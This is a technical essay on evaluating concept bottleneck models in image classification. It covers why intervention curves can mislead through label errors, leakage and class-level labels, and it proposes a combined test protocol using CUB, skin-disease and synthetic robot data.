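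Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments also give reason to doubt that a rising curve means low leakage. On CUB-Incomplete, which has 22 concepts, the curves of several leaky models stayed flat or fell. On the complete version, which has the usual 112 concepts, all of the leaky models tested improved with intervention, including those that had failed on CUB-Incomplete, although some improved only a little.

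In another experiment, Espinosa Zarlenga took an ordinary image network, picked 22 neurons near its output and treated them as concept scores. No loss trained these neurons to match the concepts. Training used the concept labels only in L_int, which overwrote the neurons with the labels and trained the network to predict the species from the result. After training, the network responded to intervention, and the neurons predicted their assigned concepts with a mean AUC of 0.81.

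Espinosa Zarlenga interprets the AUC as a sign that training for full correction encourages each neuron to represent its concept. But the labels were class-level, so a neuron that tracks groups of similar species could reach the same AUC without responding to the named attribute. The experiment shows that a network can learn to use corrections well without being directly trained to detect the corrected concepts.

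The defence also leaves out which part of the bird the information about a concept comes from, because its localisation condition concerns only where the model stores that information. A wing-colour score that the encoder computes from the head can satisfy it. Espinosa Zarlenga treats such shortcuts as a legitimate concern, but as a general problem of neural networks rather than one specific to concept-based models. The shortcut still matters to someone who looks at the wing to decide whether to correct "wing color: black", whether or not anyone calls it leakage.

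## How wrong labels can make a model that uses its concepts fail the test

A model that relies on its concepts can fail the intervention test because the labels that replace its predictions are wrong. Its accuracy may stay flat or fall as more concepts are replaced. This is a false negative, the opposite of the error in which a model passes by recognising the species and copying its list of attributes. On CUB, the risk of a false negative is greatest when researchers replace predictions with the workers' own labels. But accuracy can also fall when the labels are right, so researchers have to find out what caused the fall.

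### When the labels are worse than the predictions

Suppose the encoder gets a concept right with probability a, and the label that replaces its prediction is right with probability b, independently of the encoder. Overwriting corrects the concept if the prediction was wrong and the label is right, which happens with probability (1 − a)b. It spoils the concept if the prediction was right and the label is wrong, which happens with probability a(1 − b). The net change in the share of correct concepts is

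(1 − a)b − a(1 − b) = b − a.

With a = 0.90 and b = 0.82, overwriting corrects 8.2% of the concepts and introduces errors in 16.2%. For a bird with 112 concepts, that means about 9 corrections and 18 new errors, so the number of wrong concepts rises from about 11 to about 20.

A share a of the concepts is right before the intervention and a share b is right afterwards, so the net change is b − a whether or not independence holds. Independence only affects how many concepts change in each direction.

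If the label predictor f ignored the concepts, nine more errors would not change the predicted species. A loss of accuracy is therefore evidence that f uses them, though a researcher who expects accuracy to rise may conclude the opposite. The loss doesn't show that the encoder found the concepts in the right part of the image.

*Concept Labels Are Not Enough* applies the same reasoning to deliberately wrong values. A model that bypasses its concepts should respond weakly to both correct and incorrect interventions. The paper measures how cleanly a network represents its concepts, and the models that scored higher gained more from correct values and lost more from incorrect ones.

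The value b = 0.82 is a stand-in, taken from the rate at which Saralajew and colleagues found that workers' labels agree with class-level labels. Some of the disagreements come from errors in the class-level labels. If the worker is wrong in a share q of the disagreements, and the worker and the class-level label are rarely both wrong, then b is about 1 − 0.18q. An encoder with a = 0.90 loses correct concepts only if q is above 0.56. Since q is unknown, the example shows how a false negative can arise but can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

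### The same models with better and worse labels

*Measuring What Matters* tests the effect of label errors on synthetic robots, whose true concepts are known. The task is to sort the robots into two types based on the seven concepts that determine the type. The researchers overwrote the concepts of the same trained models once with perfect labels and once with labels from a simulated expert who is right 80% of the time on each concept. They intervened only on robots for which a correction seemed likely to change the prediction.

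| Model | Accuracy before intervention | All concepts, perfect labels | All concepts, 80% accurate labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 84.5% | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| CEM | 84.2% | 89.2% | 84.6% |
| Probabilistic CBM | 86.8% | 90.2% | 84.3% |
| Energy-based CBM | 87.3% | 91.0% | 85.4% |

The last two models improve with perfect labels and get worse with the expert's. A researcher who had only the expert's labels might conclude that these models can't use corrections.

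With the expert's labels, the plain CBM also did worse as the researchers overwrote more concepts. It reached 88.6% when they overwrote at most one concept per robot, 86.6% with at most three and 86.0% with all of them. The first correction goes to a concept that could easily change the prediction, often one the encoder is unsure about. Later corrections also replace concept predictions that were more reliable than the expert's labels.

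An average over all concepts hides this difference. Let aⱼ and bⱼ be the accuracies of the prediction and the label for concept j. For a linear f with concept values of 0 or 1, let

dⱼ = (w_yj − w_rj)(2cⱼ − 1),

which is how much the true class y gains on a rival r when concept j has its correct value instead of the wrong one. Overwriting the concepts in S then changes the expected lead of the true class by

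Σⱼ∈S dⱼ(bⱼ − aⱼ).

Labels can help if they are better than the predictions on the concepts with large dⱼ, even if they are worse on average. If they fail on those concepts, they can be useless even when their average accuracy is good.

The robots are an example of the second case. A language model that looked at the images was right on about 80% of the concepts, like the simulated expert. But its answers gave the plain CBM only 11% of the gain from perfect labels, compared with 42% for the expert. The difference came from one concept, whether the robot has knees. The CBM's detector was at chance on it (aⱼ ≈ 0.5), and so was the language model, while the expert was right 80% of the time.

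Swapping the two sources' answers about knees also swapped the results. With at most one concept overwritten per robot, accuracy rose from 83.9% to 88.5% with the language model's corrections and fell from 88.6% to 84.0% with the expert's. For CUB, this means that the workers' overall error rate isn't enough to predict an intervention curve. Researchers also need to know whether the errors fall on concepts that f weights heavily and the encoder already predicts well.

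### Workers' labels can also help

Intervening with the workers' labels can raise or lower accuracy on CUB. Shin and colleagues found that it increased the error of models trained on those labels. But in a smaller experiment, reported in an appendix to *Measuring What Matters*, overwriting every concept raised accuracy from 39.6% to 70.6%. That experiment used all 312 attributes and about 1,400 photographs of the first 25 species.

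The two results are compatible if the labels helped only because the predictions they replaced were poor. The small experiment started from a much weaker model than some CBMs trained on workers' labels, which reach nearly 60% accuracy even with 200 species. Its task was also easier, because telling 25 species apart takes at most log₂ 25 ≈ 4.6 bits, compared with 7.64 for all 200, and 312 noisy attributes carry more information than 112. The small experiment's result comes from a single run, and overwriting up to ten concepts raised accuracy by only about three points.

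### Writing "absent" for parts that nobody can see

Shin and colleagues also isolated an error caused by the intervention procedure itself. They selected CUB images for which the encoder had predicted every concept correctly (a = 1). Replacing these predictions with correct labels could not improve them and should not have changed the predicted species.

The researchers then followed a common practice, described in the appendix of Koh and colleagues' paper, of setting every concept that isn't visible to 0. In their example, a black tern's wings are out of view, so the procedure sets "wing color: black" to 0, even though the species has black wings. The species error rose steadily as they intervened on more concepts, and ended at more than seven times its value without intervention.

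Marking an attribute as absent because the body part is hidden creates an error whenever the bird has that attribute. About a fifth of the 112 class-level labels are "present". If a tenth of the concepts described hidden parts, and present and absent ones were equally likely to be hidden, this practice would create about 112 × 0.2 × 0.1 ≈ 2 errors per bird. Keeping the encoder's estimate for hidden parts would avoid these errors. A worker who ticks no wing colour because the wing is hidden creates the same kind of error, so it also affects interventions with per-image labels.

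The rising error is a false negative for the label predictor, which responded to the concepts it received. The result is less reassuring about the encoder, which counted as correct because it matched the species' list on every concept, including those for hidden parts. It must have inferred the colour of an unseen wing from something else in the picture.

### What a single wrong concept costs

Shin and colleagues also plotted the species error against the number of wrongly predicted concepts and wrote that a single mistake yields a "25% increase in task error". They don't say whether the increase is relative or in percentage points.

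Shin and colleagues' experiment with hidden parts suggests that the error rose by 25 percentage points rather than by 25% of its starting value, assuming that the two experiments used similar models. If the error on images without concept mistakes could grow more than sevenfold when parts were hidden, it must have started below 1/7, or about 14%. A relative increase of 25% would then add less than four percentage points, but Shin and colleagues describe the rise as rapid and use it to argue that correcting a few concepts can greatly improve accuracy.

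Even so, the figure compares different photographs and doesn't measure the effect of changing one value. Images with a concept mistake may be harder in other ways, and the encoder may tend to make mistakes on attributes that separate similar species. We therefore can't multiply 25 points by the nine extra errors in the calculation above.

### Curves that fall even with good labels

Koh and colleagues trained a control model on knee X-rays, and its error rose slightly when they inserted true concept values. Wrong labels can't be the main cause, because inserting the same labels substantially reduced the error of the other X-ray models. The control model failed because its scores did not line up well with the true concepts. It was a joint model with a concept weight of λ = 0.01 instead of the usual 1.

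As an extreme example, suppose the encoder stores the severity of a bone spur with the wrong sign, and f reverses the sign again. The model's predictions are perfect, but if a radiologist enters the true severity of 2, f treats it as −2. The model depends heavily on this score, but the score is the negative of the severity it is named after. The model's failure on the test is therefore correct, unlike a failure caused by wrong labels.

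The value of λ alone doesn't reveal the problem. Koh and colleagues used λ = 0.01 for their regular joint model on CUB, where the concept loss is a sum over 112 concepts instead of ten. Comparing the scores with careful concept labels is a better check because it would expose the reversed sign.

Inserted values can also be unlike those f was trained on, as with the arbitrary percentiles used in the joint CUB model. A version that took probabilities as input improved when intervened on with the same reference labels, so label errors don't explain the difference between the two versions.

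The skin-disease models of Shin and colleagues are harder to diagnose. Intervention increased the error of their sequential and joint SkinCon models. They tried concept weights of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 5 for the joint models, and none produced a model that improved. Several simple explanations don't fit:

- Label errors alone are unlikely, because an independent model improved with the same labels.
- Percentiles can't be the whole cause, because the error also rose in a joint model whose f takes probabilities.
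- Too little weight on the concepts is an incomplete explanation, because the sequential models failed too, and their encoders train only on concepts.

Shin and colleagues themselves suspect that the cause is leakage combined with a limited set of concepts. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) gives a similar explanation for CBMs whose error rises when several concepts are overwritten. Two kinds of model that limit the leaked information improved more reliably under intervention. On Animals with Attributes 2, where all the models retained little of this information, intervention worked about equally well for each.

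### Separating label errors from other causes

A simple control is to replace a model's concept predictions with the same predictions rounded to 0 or 1. Rounding doesn't switch any concept between present and absent, and the control doesn't introduce label errors. If accuracy still falls, the cause is either how the model handles an intervention or the information lost in rounding.

*Measuring What Matters* ran this control on the robots. The table gives the percentage-point change in accuracy on the robots selected for intervention, averaged over three limits on the number of corrections. The last column, the difference between the other two, is the benefit of having the true values. The label-free CBM in the last row learned from automatically labelled concepts that a language model proposed.

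| Model | Own rounded answers | True labels | Benefit of true values |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 0.0 | +25.4 | 25.4 |
| CEM | −16.4 | +18.0 | 34.4 |
| Probabilistic CBM | −15.3 | +3.2 | 18.5 |
| Energy-based CBM | −11.2 | −1.6 | 9.6 |
| Label-free CBM | −7.8 | −7.8 | 0.0 |

The energy-based CBM uses its concepts, although its slight loss of accuracy with perfect labels makes it look as if it doesn't. It was almost ten points more accurate with the true concept values than with its own predictions of them. The loss occurs because the model predicts the type directly from the image until someone intervenes, and from the concepts afterwards.

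Inserting true values did not improve the label-free CBM's accuracy. *Measuring What Matters* attributes the drop in accuracy to leakage, because f had relied on details of the scores that any overwriting removes. Unfamiliar values could also contribute, since interventions on this model insert the 5th or 95th percentile of each score. Retraining f on the rounded scores would help separate these explanations. If accuracy recovered, f had probably been reacting to unfamiliar values, but if it stayed low, rounding had removed information that f needed.

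Running the same control on the SkinCon models of Shin and colleagues would show whether rounding alone increases the models' error. If it doesn't, the most likely causes are the experts' labels or the limited set of concepts. Training a classifier on the experts' labels alone would then show how well the concepts can predict the diagnosis.

A fall in accuracy can also have two causes at once. On the 25 CUB species, a label-free CBM's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 44.5% when the researchers replaced all its concepts with the workers' labels. The CBM trained on those labels reached only 70.6% with the same replacements. The limits of the labels could explain a fall to about 70%, but the remaining 26 points probably come from leakage or unfamiliar values.

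Human corrections are another way to check whether bad labels cause a flat curve. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) asked 12 dermatology specialists and trainees to diagnose ten skin images each with the help of a CBM trained on SkinCon. Seven of them made 93 interventions in total, but the model's diagnoses did not become more accurate overall. Worse concept labels don't explain this, because the changes mostly maintained or improved the precision and recall of the concepts.

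Only 14 of the 93 interventions changed the model's diagnosis, which suggests that f gave little weight to the concepts that participants adjusted. Furby and colleagues conclude that the model and the participants weighted concepts differently. The sample is small, though, and they classified 45 of the interventions as exploring the model or expressing uncertainty, not as correcting clear errors.

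In their second experiment, 104 people played blackjack. One model identified 99.8% of the concepts correctly, which left little room for improvement, and interventions reduced its accuracy. Interventions on a less accurate model maintained or improved its accuracy. The difference b − a predicts this pattern, but exploration contributed here too, since 73 of the 84 interventions on the accurate model were not clear corrections.

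### Errors in training, overwriting and scoring

Label errors can also distort an experiment before or after the intervention. Park and colleagues found that noise in the training labels lowers the end point of the intervention curve. This can make bottleneck models look worse at using concepts than they would if trained on clean labels.

Errors in the labels used for scoring make the encoder look worse than it is. If its predictions and the scoring labels are right with probabilities a and b, independently, the measured concept accuracy is

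ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

With a = 0.90 and b = 0.82, an encoder that is right 90% of the time scores 75.6% against the workers' labels. Always answering "absent" would score about 75%, so a researcher could wrongly conclude that the encoder had learned nothing.

Class-level labels often push the conclusion the other way, because their errors follow the species and so favour an encoder that copies the species' list. The direction of the bias therefore depends on both where the wrong labels enter and what kind of errors they contain:

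| Where wrong labels enter | Errors that vary from image to image | Errors shared by a whole species |
|---|---|---|
| Training labels | Lower the end point and make the model look unable to use concepts | Reward an encoder for inferring attributes from the species, which can make it look as if it detects them |
| Overwriting labels | Spoil correct predictions and make a model that uses its concepts look as if it doesn't | Give f information about the species and make interventions look more useful than they are |
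| Scoring labels | Make an accurate encoder look inaccurate | Penalise an encoder that reports what is visible and favour one that copies the species' list |

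## Test designs that separate concept use from knowledge of the class

The usual intervention test replaces the model's concept values with the values listed for the bird's species. Other designs insert false values, use values from people who look at the photograph, or change the bird in the image. *Measuring What Matters* surveys 123 papers on concept bottleneck models since 2020, and the CUB bird dataset appears in 72 of them, so the choice of test design affects much of the field.

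### Deliberately wrong values

If f uses the concepts, inserting false values should lower its accuracy. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* compares correct and wrong interventions on three models and relates the results to a "concept integrity score", which describes how a network organises its evidence for the concepts.

The score concerns the network's filters, units that each respond to some visual pattern. The researchers sort the filters of one layer into 16 groups with similar responses. They then calculate two quantities:

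- Group coherence (GC) is high if the filters in a group all respond mainly to the same concept. For each filter, it divides the correlation with the group's main concept by the filter's highest correlation with any concept, and it averages these ratios.
- Concept coverage (CC) is the average share of a concept's relevant filters that lie in a single group.

The integrity score is √(GC · CC), so a model needs both to score well. On CUB, the results were:

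| Model | GC | CC | Integrity score | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 0.610 | 0.409 | 0.500 | 90.8% | 65.3% |
| CEM | 0.759 | 0.172 | 0.362 | 91.5% | 68.8% |
| CBM with grouping penalty | 0.858 | 0.443 | 0.617 | 90.6% | 68.7% |

The grouping penalty pushes filters in the same group to respond alike. The CEM, which had the lowest score, gained less from correct values than the two CBMs and lost less than the penalised CBM when every value was wrong.

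The evidence linking the score to these responses is weak, because it comes from three models with one training run each. The ordinary CBM gained at least as much from correct values as the penalised one, despite its lower score. On a set of celebrity faces, it did so with the lowest score of the three. A simpler explanation is that a CEM still passes vectors computed from the image to f after an intervention, which reduces the effect of any inserted value. The score also depends on the number of groups. For the penalised CBM, it fell from 0.69 with eight groups to 0.38 with 64.

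Inserting wrong values makes the test more sensitive because it tests f's response to concepts that the encoder already predicts correctly. With 112 concepts and a concept accuracy of 90.6%, inserting all the wrong values changes about 101 concepts per bird, compared with about 11 when inserting all the correct ones.

But inverted values, like correct ones, don't test the encoder. In a strict bottleneck, full intervention replaces every concept score, so the output is f(1 − c), and a model that recognises the species and looks up its concept list would show the same fall. A fall is evidence that f responds to the values, not that the scores came from the wing or the beak. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* makes the same distinction and gives an example in which masking parts of a hummingbird raised the scores for several of the masked concepts.

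The fall in accuracy is also hard to interpret as a measure of f. Reversing all 112 labels removes no information about the species, since each reversed list still belongs to one species. But it produces a bird with about 80% of all attributes present, compared with about 20% for real birds. Some of the lost accuracy may reflect f's response to an impossible bird. Verghese and colleagues point out that even correct interventions can create this problem if a researcher changes one concept but not a related one. Inserting the labels of another real species would at least produce a plausible list.

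### Graded labels from people who look at the photograph

Better labels would help settle whether the species' list or the worker is usually wrong. The closest CUB has to such labels is a set of 4,984 that Collins and colleagues collected from 89 people, who gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers.

This format lets people express doubt about a wing they can't see, whereas a yes-or-no label forces them to guess. Researchers also don't have to interpret the original certainty ratings. When Collins and colleagues tried different numerical values for "probably", the accuracy of CEMs after intervention sometimes changed dramatically. Accuracy also depended on whether they assumed a worker's doubt applied to every colour in a group or only to a few.

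The participants assigned substantial probability to attributes outside the usual 112. A person may therefore see a useful feature of the bird that f has no input for.

The set covers at most 178 photographs, or about 3% of the test images, which is too few to settle the dispute. If a model classifies half of them correctly, its measured accuracy has a standard error of about 3.7 percentage points. The interface also started each probability at 50%, and answers of 50% were common, so some of them may be untouched defaults rather than signs of real doubt.

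Having several people label the same photograph would help more than having one person grade an answer carefully. Suppose each person mislabels a visible attribute with probability e, independently of the others. Two people then disagree with probability

2e(1 − e).

The original workers contradict the species' list on 18% of labels. If workers' mistakes caused all of these conflicts, e would be 0.18 and two people labeling the same photograph would disagree on about 30% of the labels. They would almost always agree if real differences between birds caused all of the conflicts. Researchers should calculate the disagreement rate only for visible parts, because people guess differently about hidden ones.

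The 30% is an upper estimate, since mistakes that cluster in a few difficult attributes produce less disagreement. Like a majority vote, the method also misses mistakes that people share. Collins and colleagues show photographs labelled by several participants, whose answers differ considerably, especially for wing shape and wing pattern. This suggests that human error is a large part of the problem, although models had misclassified many of their photographs.

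### Experts who make mistakes

A model could also learn when to rely on a person. In *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025) give each concept predictor an extra output that defers to a human. Training applies a penalty of one for each wrong answer, whether the model's or the human's, plus a penalty of λ each time the model defers.

Suppose that, for a particular image and concept, the model is right with probability a and the human with probability b. Predicting costs 1 − a on average and asking costs λ + 1 − b, so the model should ask only if

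b − a > λ.

This is the difference that determines whether overwriting adds more correct values than it destroys, with a charge for the person's time.

On CUB, Pugnana and colleagues simulated the human's concept labels from the workers' certainty ratings, but the simulated human always knew the species. For fees up to 0.05, the model passed almost every species decision to the human and was right almost every time, so we can learn little about its concepts from these results. At higher fees, they compared the full model with a version that could not ask about concepts and found no significant difference in species accuracy. They conclude that asking fallible people about concepts brought no advantage.

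The fee of 0.10 explains part of this result. Concept accuracy levelled off at about 95%, so even a perfect expert would be only about five points more reliable than the model on average. Questions could therefore be worth the fee only for the minority of concepts that the model was unsure about.

In one example, the model selected five concepts to query for a sparrow partly covered by grass, and the answers changed its prediction from the wrong species to the right one. But one of the parts queried, the bird's back, is barely visible in the photograph.

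The design has a weakness on CUB. If class-level labels define the right answer, a person who guesses the species' usual back plumage counts as reliable, and one who reports unusual plumage counts as mistaken. The model would then learn to ask people who know the attributes listed for the species. Careful labels for each photograph would avoid this, and the same training method could use them unchanged.

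### Birds with one attribute replaced

Changing the photograph tests the encoder directly. Bader and colleagues made synthetic images of birds, each with one attribute that its species usually lacks, such as a yellow crown on a blue jay. Reviewers judged 98.9% of the new attributes to be correctly labelled for the 17 concepts that the set shares with the usual 112.

The detection rate alone can be misleading, because a model that marks many attributes as present will also detect many of the new ones. Subtracting the percentage of images in which the model still predicts the removed attribute is a simple correction. A model that gets both attributes right in every image would score 100, one that predicts only the attributes listed for the species would score −100, and one that ignores the image would score about 0 if it predicts both attributes equally often.

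Volunteers score 91 on this measure, and the CEM scores 33. The independent CBM scores −8 with class-level labels and 6 with per-image labels. Training on annotators' confidence instead of zeros and ones doesn't help much. With class-level confidence values, the independent CBM scores 7, mainly because it rarely predicts either attribute.

Bader and colleagues also tested six networks trained to match images with text, such as CLIP. These networks chose one attribute from each group, or none, and scored between 12 and 27. They picked the removed attribute in 18% to 27% of images, compared with 9% for random choice. None of them trained on CUB's class-level labels, so a model can learn to associate blue jays with blue crowns from ordinary pictures and captions. Replacing CUB's labels would therefore not fully eliminate the tendency to pick removed attributes.

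Bader and colleagues kept only the 33 species for which a bird classifier identified all 20 trial images, so these species may also be unusually easy to recognise. A strong resemblance to the species could make its usual attributes harder for a model to ignore. Running the same models on synthetic birds without a replaced attribute would show how much of the failure comes from the artificial images.

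These tests cover only the encoder's output, so they don't show whether f uses it. They complement wrong-value interventions, which test only f.

### Robots whose rule is known

Nobody knows how a model ought to weigh the concepts on CUB, but in the robot benchmark from *Measuring What Matters*, the researchers wrote the formula that sets the probability that a robot belongs to one of two types. The formula uses some of the nine body parts that vary across the benchmark's 7,680 robots.

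The concept labels here can't be looked up from the robot's type. The type provides at most one bit of information, while the seven relevant concepts can hold up to seven bits. Two robots of the same type can have different heads, hands and feet, so correct labels have to be based on the individual robot.

The benchmark also includes a check of the intervention test itself. The researchers trained one CBM that couldn't use the concept "has knees", because its weight in f was forced to zero, and another with no restriction. Correcting every concept raised accuracy by only one to two points in the restricted model, compared with about eight in the other, so the test detected the missing reliance. Before intervention, the restricted model was the more accurate of the two, because its encoder could only guess about knees and f ignored those guesses.

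Another experiment tests the effect of missing concepts separately from that of wrong labels. The researchers replaced "foot shape" with six kinds of foot, but 40% of the test robots had a kind that was not on the list. After they corrected every listed concept, the CBM classified 77% of those robots correctly and 92% of the rest. When "foot shape" was available, the figures for the same two groups were 91% and 93%. Accuracy can therefore stop rising during intervention because the list lacks a concept needed to describe the image, even if every label is right.

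Neither the encoder nor the language model could detect the knees, which also shows that a synthetic benchmark can have the same problem as CUB. A perfect correction may supply a detail that nobody could see at that image size. Researchers would need to measure what people can see before treating the gain as realistic.

The robots' main limitation as a stand-in for CUB is that an encoder can't infer a robot's parts from its type, as it can infer a bird's from its species, because a robot's type doesn't determine parts such as its feet. However, the generator controls how often each combination of parts appears. Researchers could use it to create 200 robot "species" with fixed parts, train a model on class-level labels, and then test it on robots with mixed parts, for which they would know the correct value of every concept.

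### Swapping the concept set

*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing relevant and irrelevant concepts as a standard test. When the concepts were random strings or terms from Roman law, the paper's models still correctly classified more than 85% of the photographs in a set with 100 everyday classes.

The cause was the models' linear form. Let h(x) be the features that a fixed image network computes, W_c the matrix that converts them into concept scores, and W_f the matrix that converts the scores into classes. The output is

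W_f W_c h(x) = W h(x), where W = W_f W_c.

When the concept encoder and the label predictor are both linear, together they are equivalent to a single linear classifier, so the names of the concepts make almost no difference to accuracy. Tapli and colleagues add a non-linear step to the concept encoder so that accuracy depends on which concepts the model receives.

Comparing a real concept set with an irrelevant one suits models that learn concept scores from the similarity between each image and a text, because an irrelevant phrase then provides little information about the class. With class-level labels, the irrelevant set could do as well as the real one, because a non-linear encoder can learn any fixed list of labels for each species, including an arbitrary code. That result would reveal a problem with the labels, but it wouldn't show what a model trained on the real attributes had learned.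 Each concept set also requires a new model, so the comparison evaluates a training method rather than one finished model.

### A combined protocol

The following protocol is an inference from this evidence, not an established method. Researchers take one trained CBM, one set of test photographs and one fixed set of random orders for the concept groups. They then draw a separate curve for each source of inserted values:

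1. The model's own predictions, rounded to 0 or 1.
2. The class-level labels of the correct species, once for all parts and once for visible parts only.
3. Per-image labels for visible parts, from several careful observers. Hidden parts keep the model's estimates.
4. The class-level labels of another species, chosen at random for each photograph.
5. Arbitrary codes, with a fixed string of 112 random bits for each species.

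Rounding the predictions is the same control that *Measuring What Matters* ran on its robots. CUB's body-part locations can be used to determine what is visible.

Let A_all and A_visible be the accuracies after inserting class-level labels for all parts and for visible parts, and A_image the accuracy with the observers' labels. Then

A_all − A_image = (A_all − A_visible) + (A_visible − A_image).

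The first bracket is the benefit of labeling hidden parts. The second is the benefit of describing a typical bird instead of the one in the photograph, plus any harm from the observers' remaining mistakes.

The table gives the expected curves for three idealised models. The first detects visible attributes, and the second recognises the species and outputs the attributes listed for it. Both have the same f, trained on class-level labels. The third has a side channel from the image and does not use its concept scores.

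| Inserted values | Uses visual concepts | Reads the species | Bypasses its concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own rounded predictions | Flat | Flat | Flat |
| Correct species' labels, all parts | Rises to nearly 100% | Rises to nearly 100% | Flat |
| Per-image labels, typical birds | Rises where the encoder was wrong | Rises where the encoder was wrong | Flat |
| Per-image labels, unusual plumage | Starts low and stays low | Starts high and falls | Flat |
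| Another species' labels | Falls to nearly 0%, with predictions moving to that species | Falls to nearly 0%, with predictions moving to that species | Flat |
| Arbitrary codes | Falls to about 0.5% | Falls to about 0.5% | Flat |

Images of birds with unusual plumage can distinguish the first two models. Shin and colleagues studied black terns with white underparts. Entering "white" for these birds changes nothing in the visual model, which already predicts white, but it can make the species reader predict the wrong species. CUB has few such photographs, but the synthetic birds could supply thousands of images, with predictions scored against the original species.

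Intervening with concept labels from another species is mainly a way to detect whether a model bypasses its concepts. In a strict bottleneck, the result after replacing every concept is uninformative, because f would predict the other species almost every time, whatever the encoder did. In a CEM or a model with a side channel, the share of predictions that stay with the original species shows how much the rest of the model can override the concepts.

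Before the end point, predictions should switch to the other species at the same pace as correct labels fix predictions for a misidentified bird. If f chooses the closest list and the two species differ in eight of the 28 groups, half of the predictions will have switched after 14 groups. A much later switch would suggest that f depends on something else.

Researchers can train a second model from scratch with an arbitrary code for each species in place of its attribute list. This model can learn only to recognise the species, so its intervention curve is a baseline for what species recognition alone produces. If the original model's curve with class-level labels looks like this baseline, it provides no evidence that the model learned visual concepts. Giving each species another species' attribute list works better than using random bits, because it preserves the distances between the lists.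 Inserting the codes only into the finished model is uninformative, since f has never seen them.

Researchers should look at every step of each curve, because corrections can do harm along the way even when the end point improves. Verghese and colleagues found this on CUB. In a simulation with five known concepts, they also checked all 120 possible orders of correction. Without special training, 84% of the orders passed through a state worse than no intervention.

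Collecting the observers' labels would be the main expense. With 1,000 photographs, 28 groups and three observers, the protocol needs 84,000 judgments, about 17 times as many as Collins and colleagues collected. If two sets of labels lead to different outcomes on 10% of the photographs, the difference in accuracy has a standard error of at most √(0.1/1,000), or one percentage point.

Even with perfect labels, interventions on the concepts can't always distinguish an encoder that detects the concepts visually from one that infers them from the species. On a typical bird in full view, both can output the same 112 scores. If g₁(x) = g₂(x), then f gives the same answer for both encoders after any given replacement of those scores, so telling them apart requires changing the photograph.

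Replacing one attribute in the photograph still leaves it unclear which other cue the encoder uses. If a bird's black wings are changed to white, an encoder that infers wing color from the black back will wrongly predict black wings, and so will one that infers it from the species. Distinguishing the two encoders would require images that change the back and the wings independently.

Real models will also mix the three types. A CEM that changes its prediction for half of the birds when it receives another species' labels might rely moderately on its concepts for every bird, or fully for some birds and hardly at all for others. The average curve is the same in both cases, so researchers would have to examine how each bird's class scores change.
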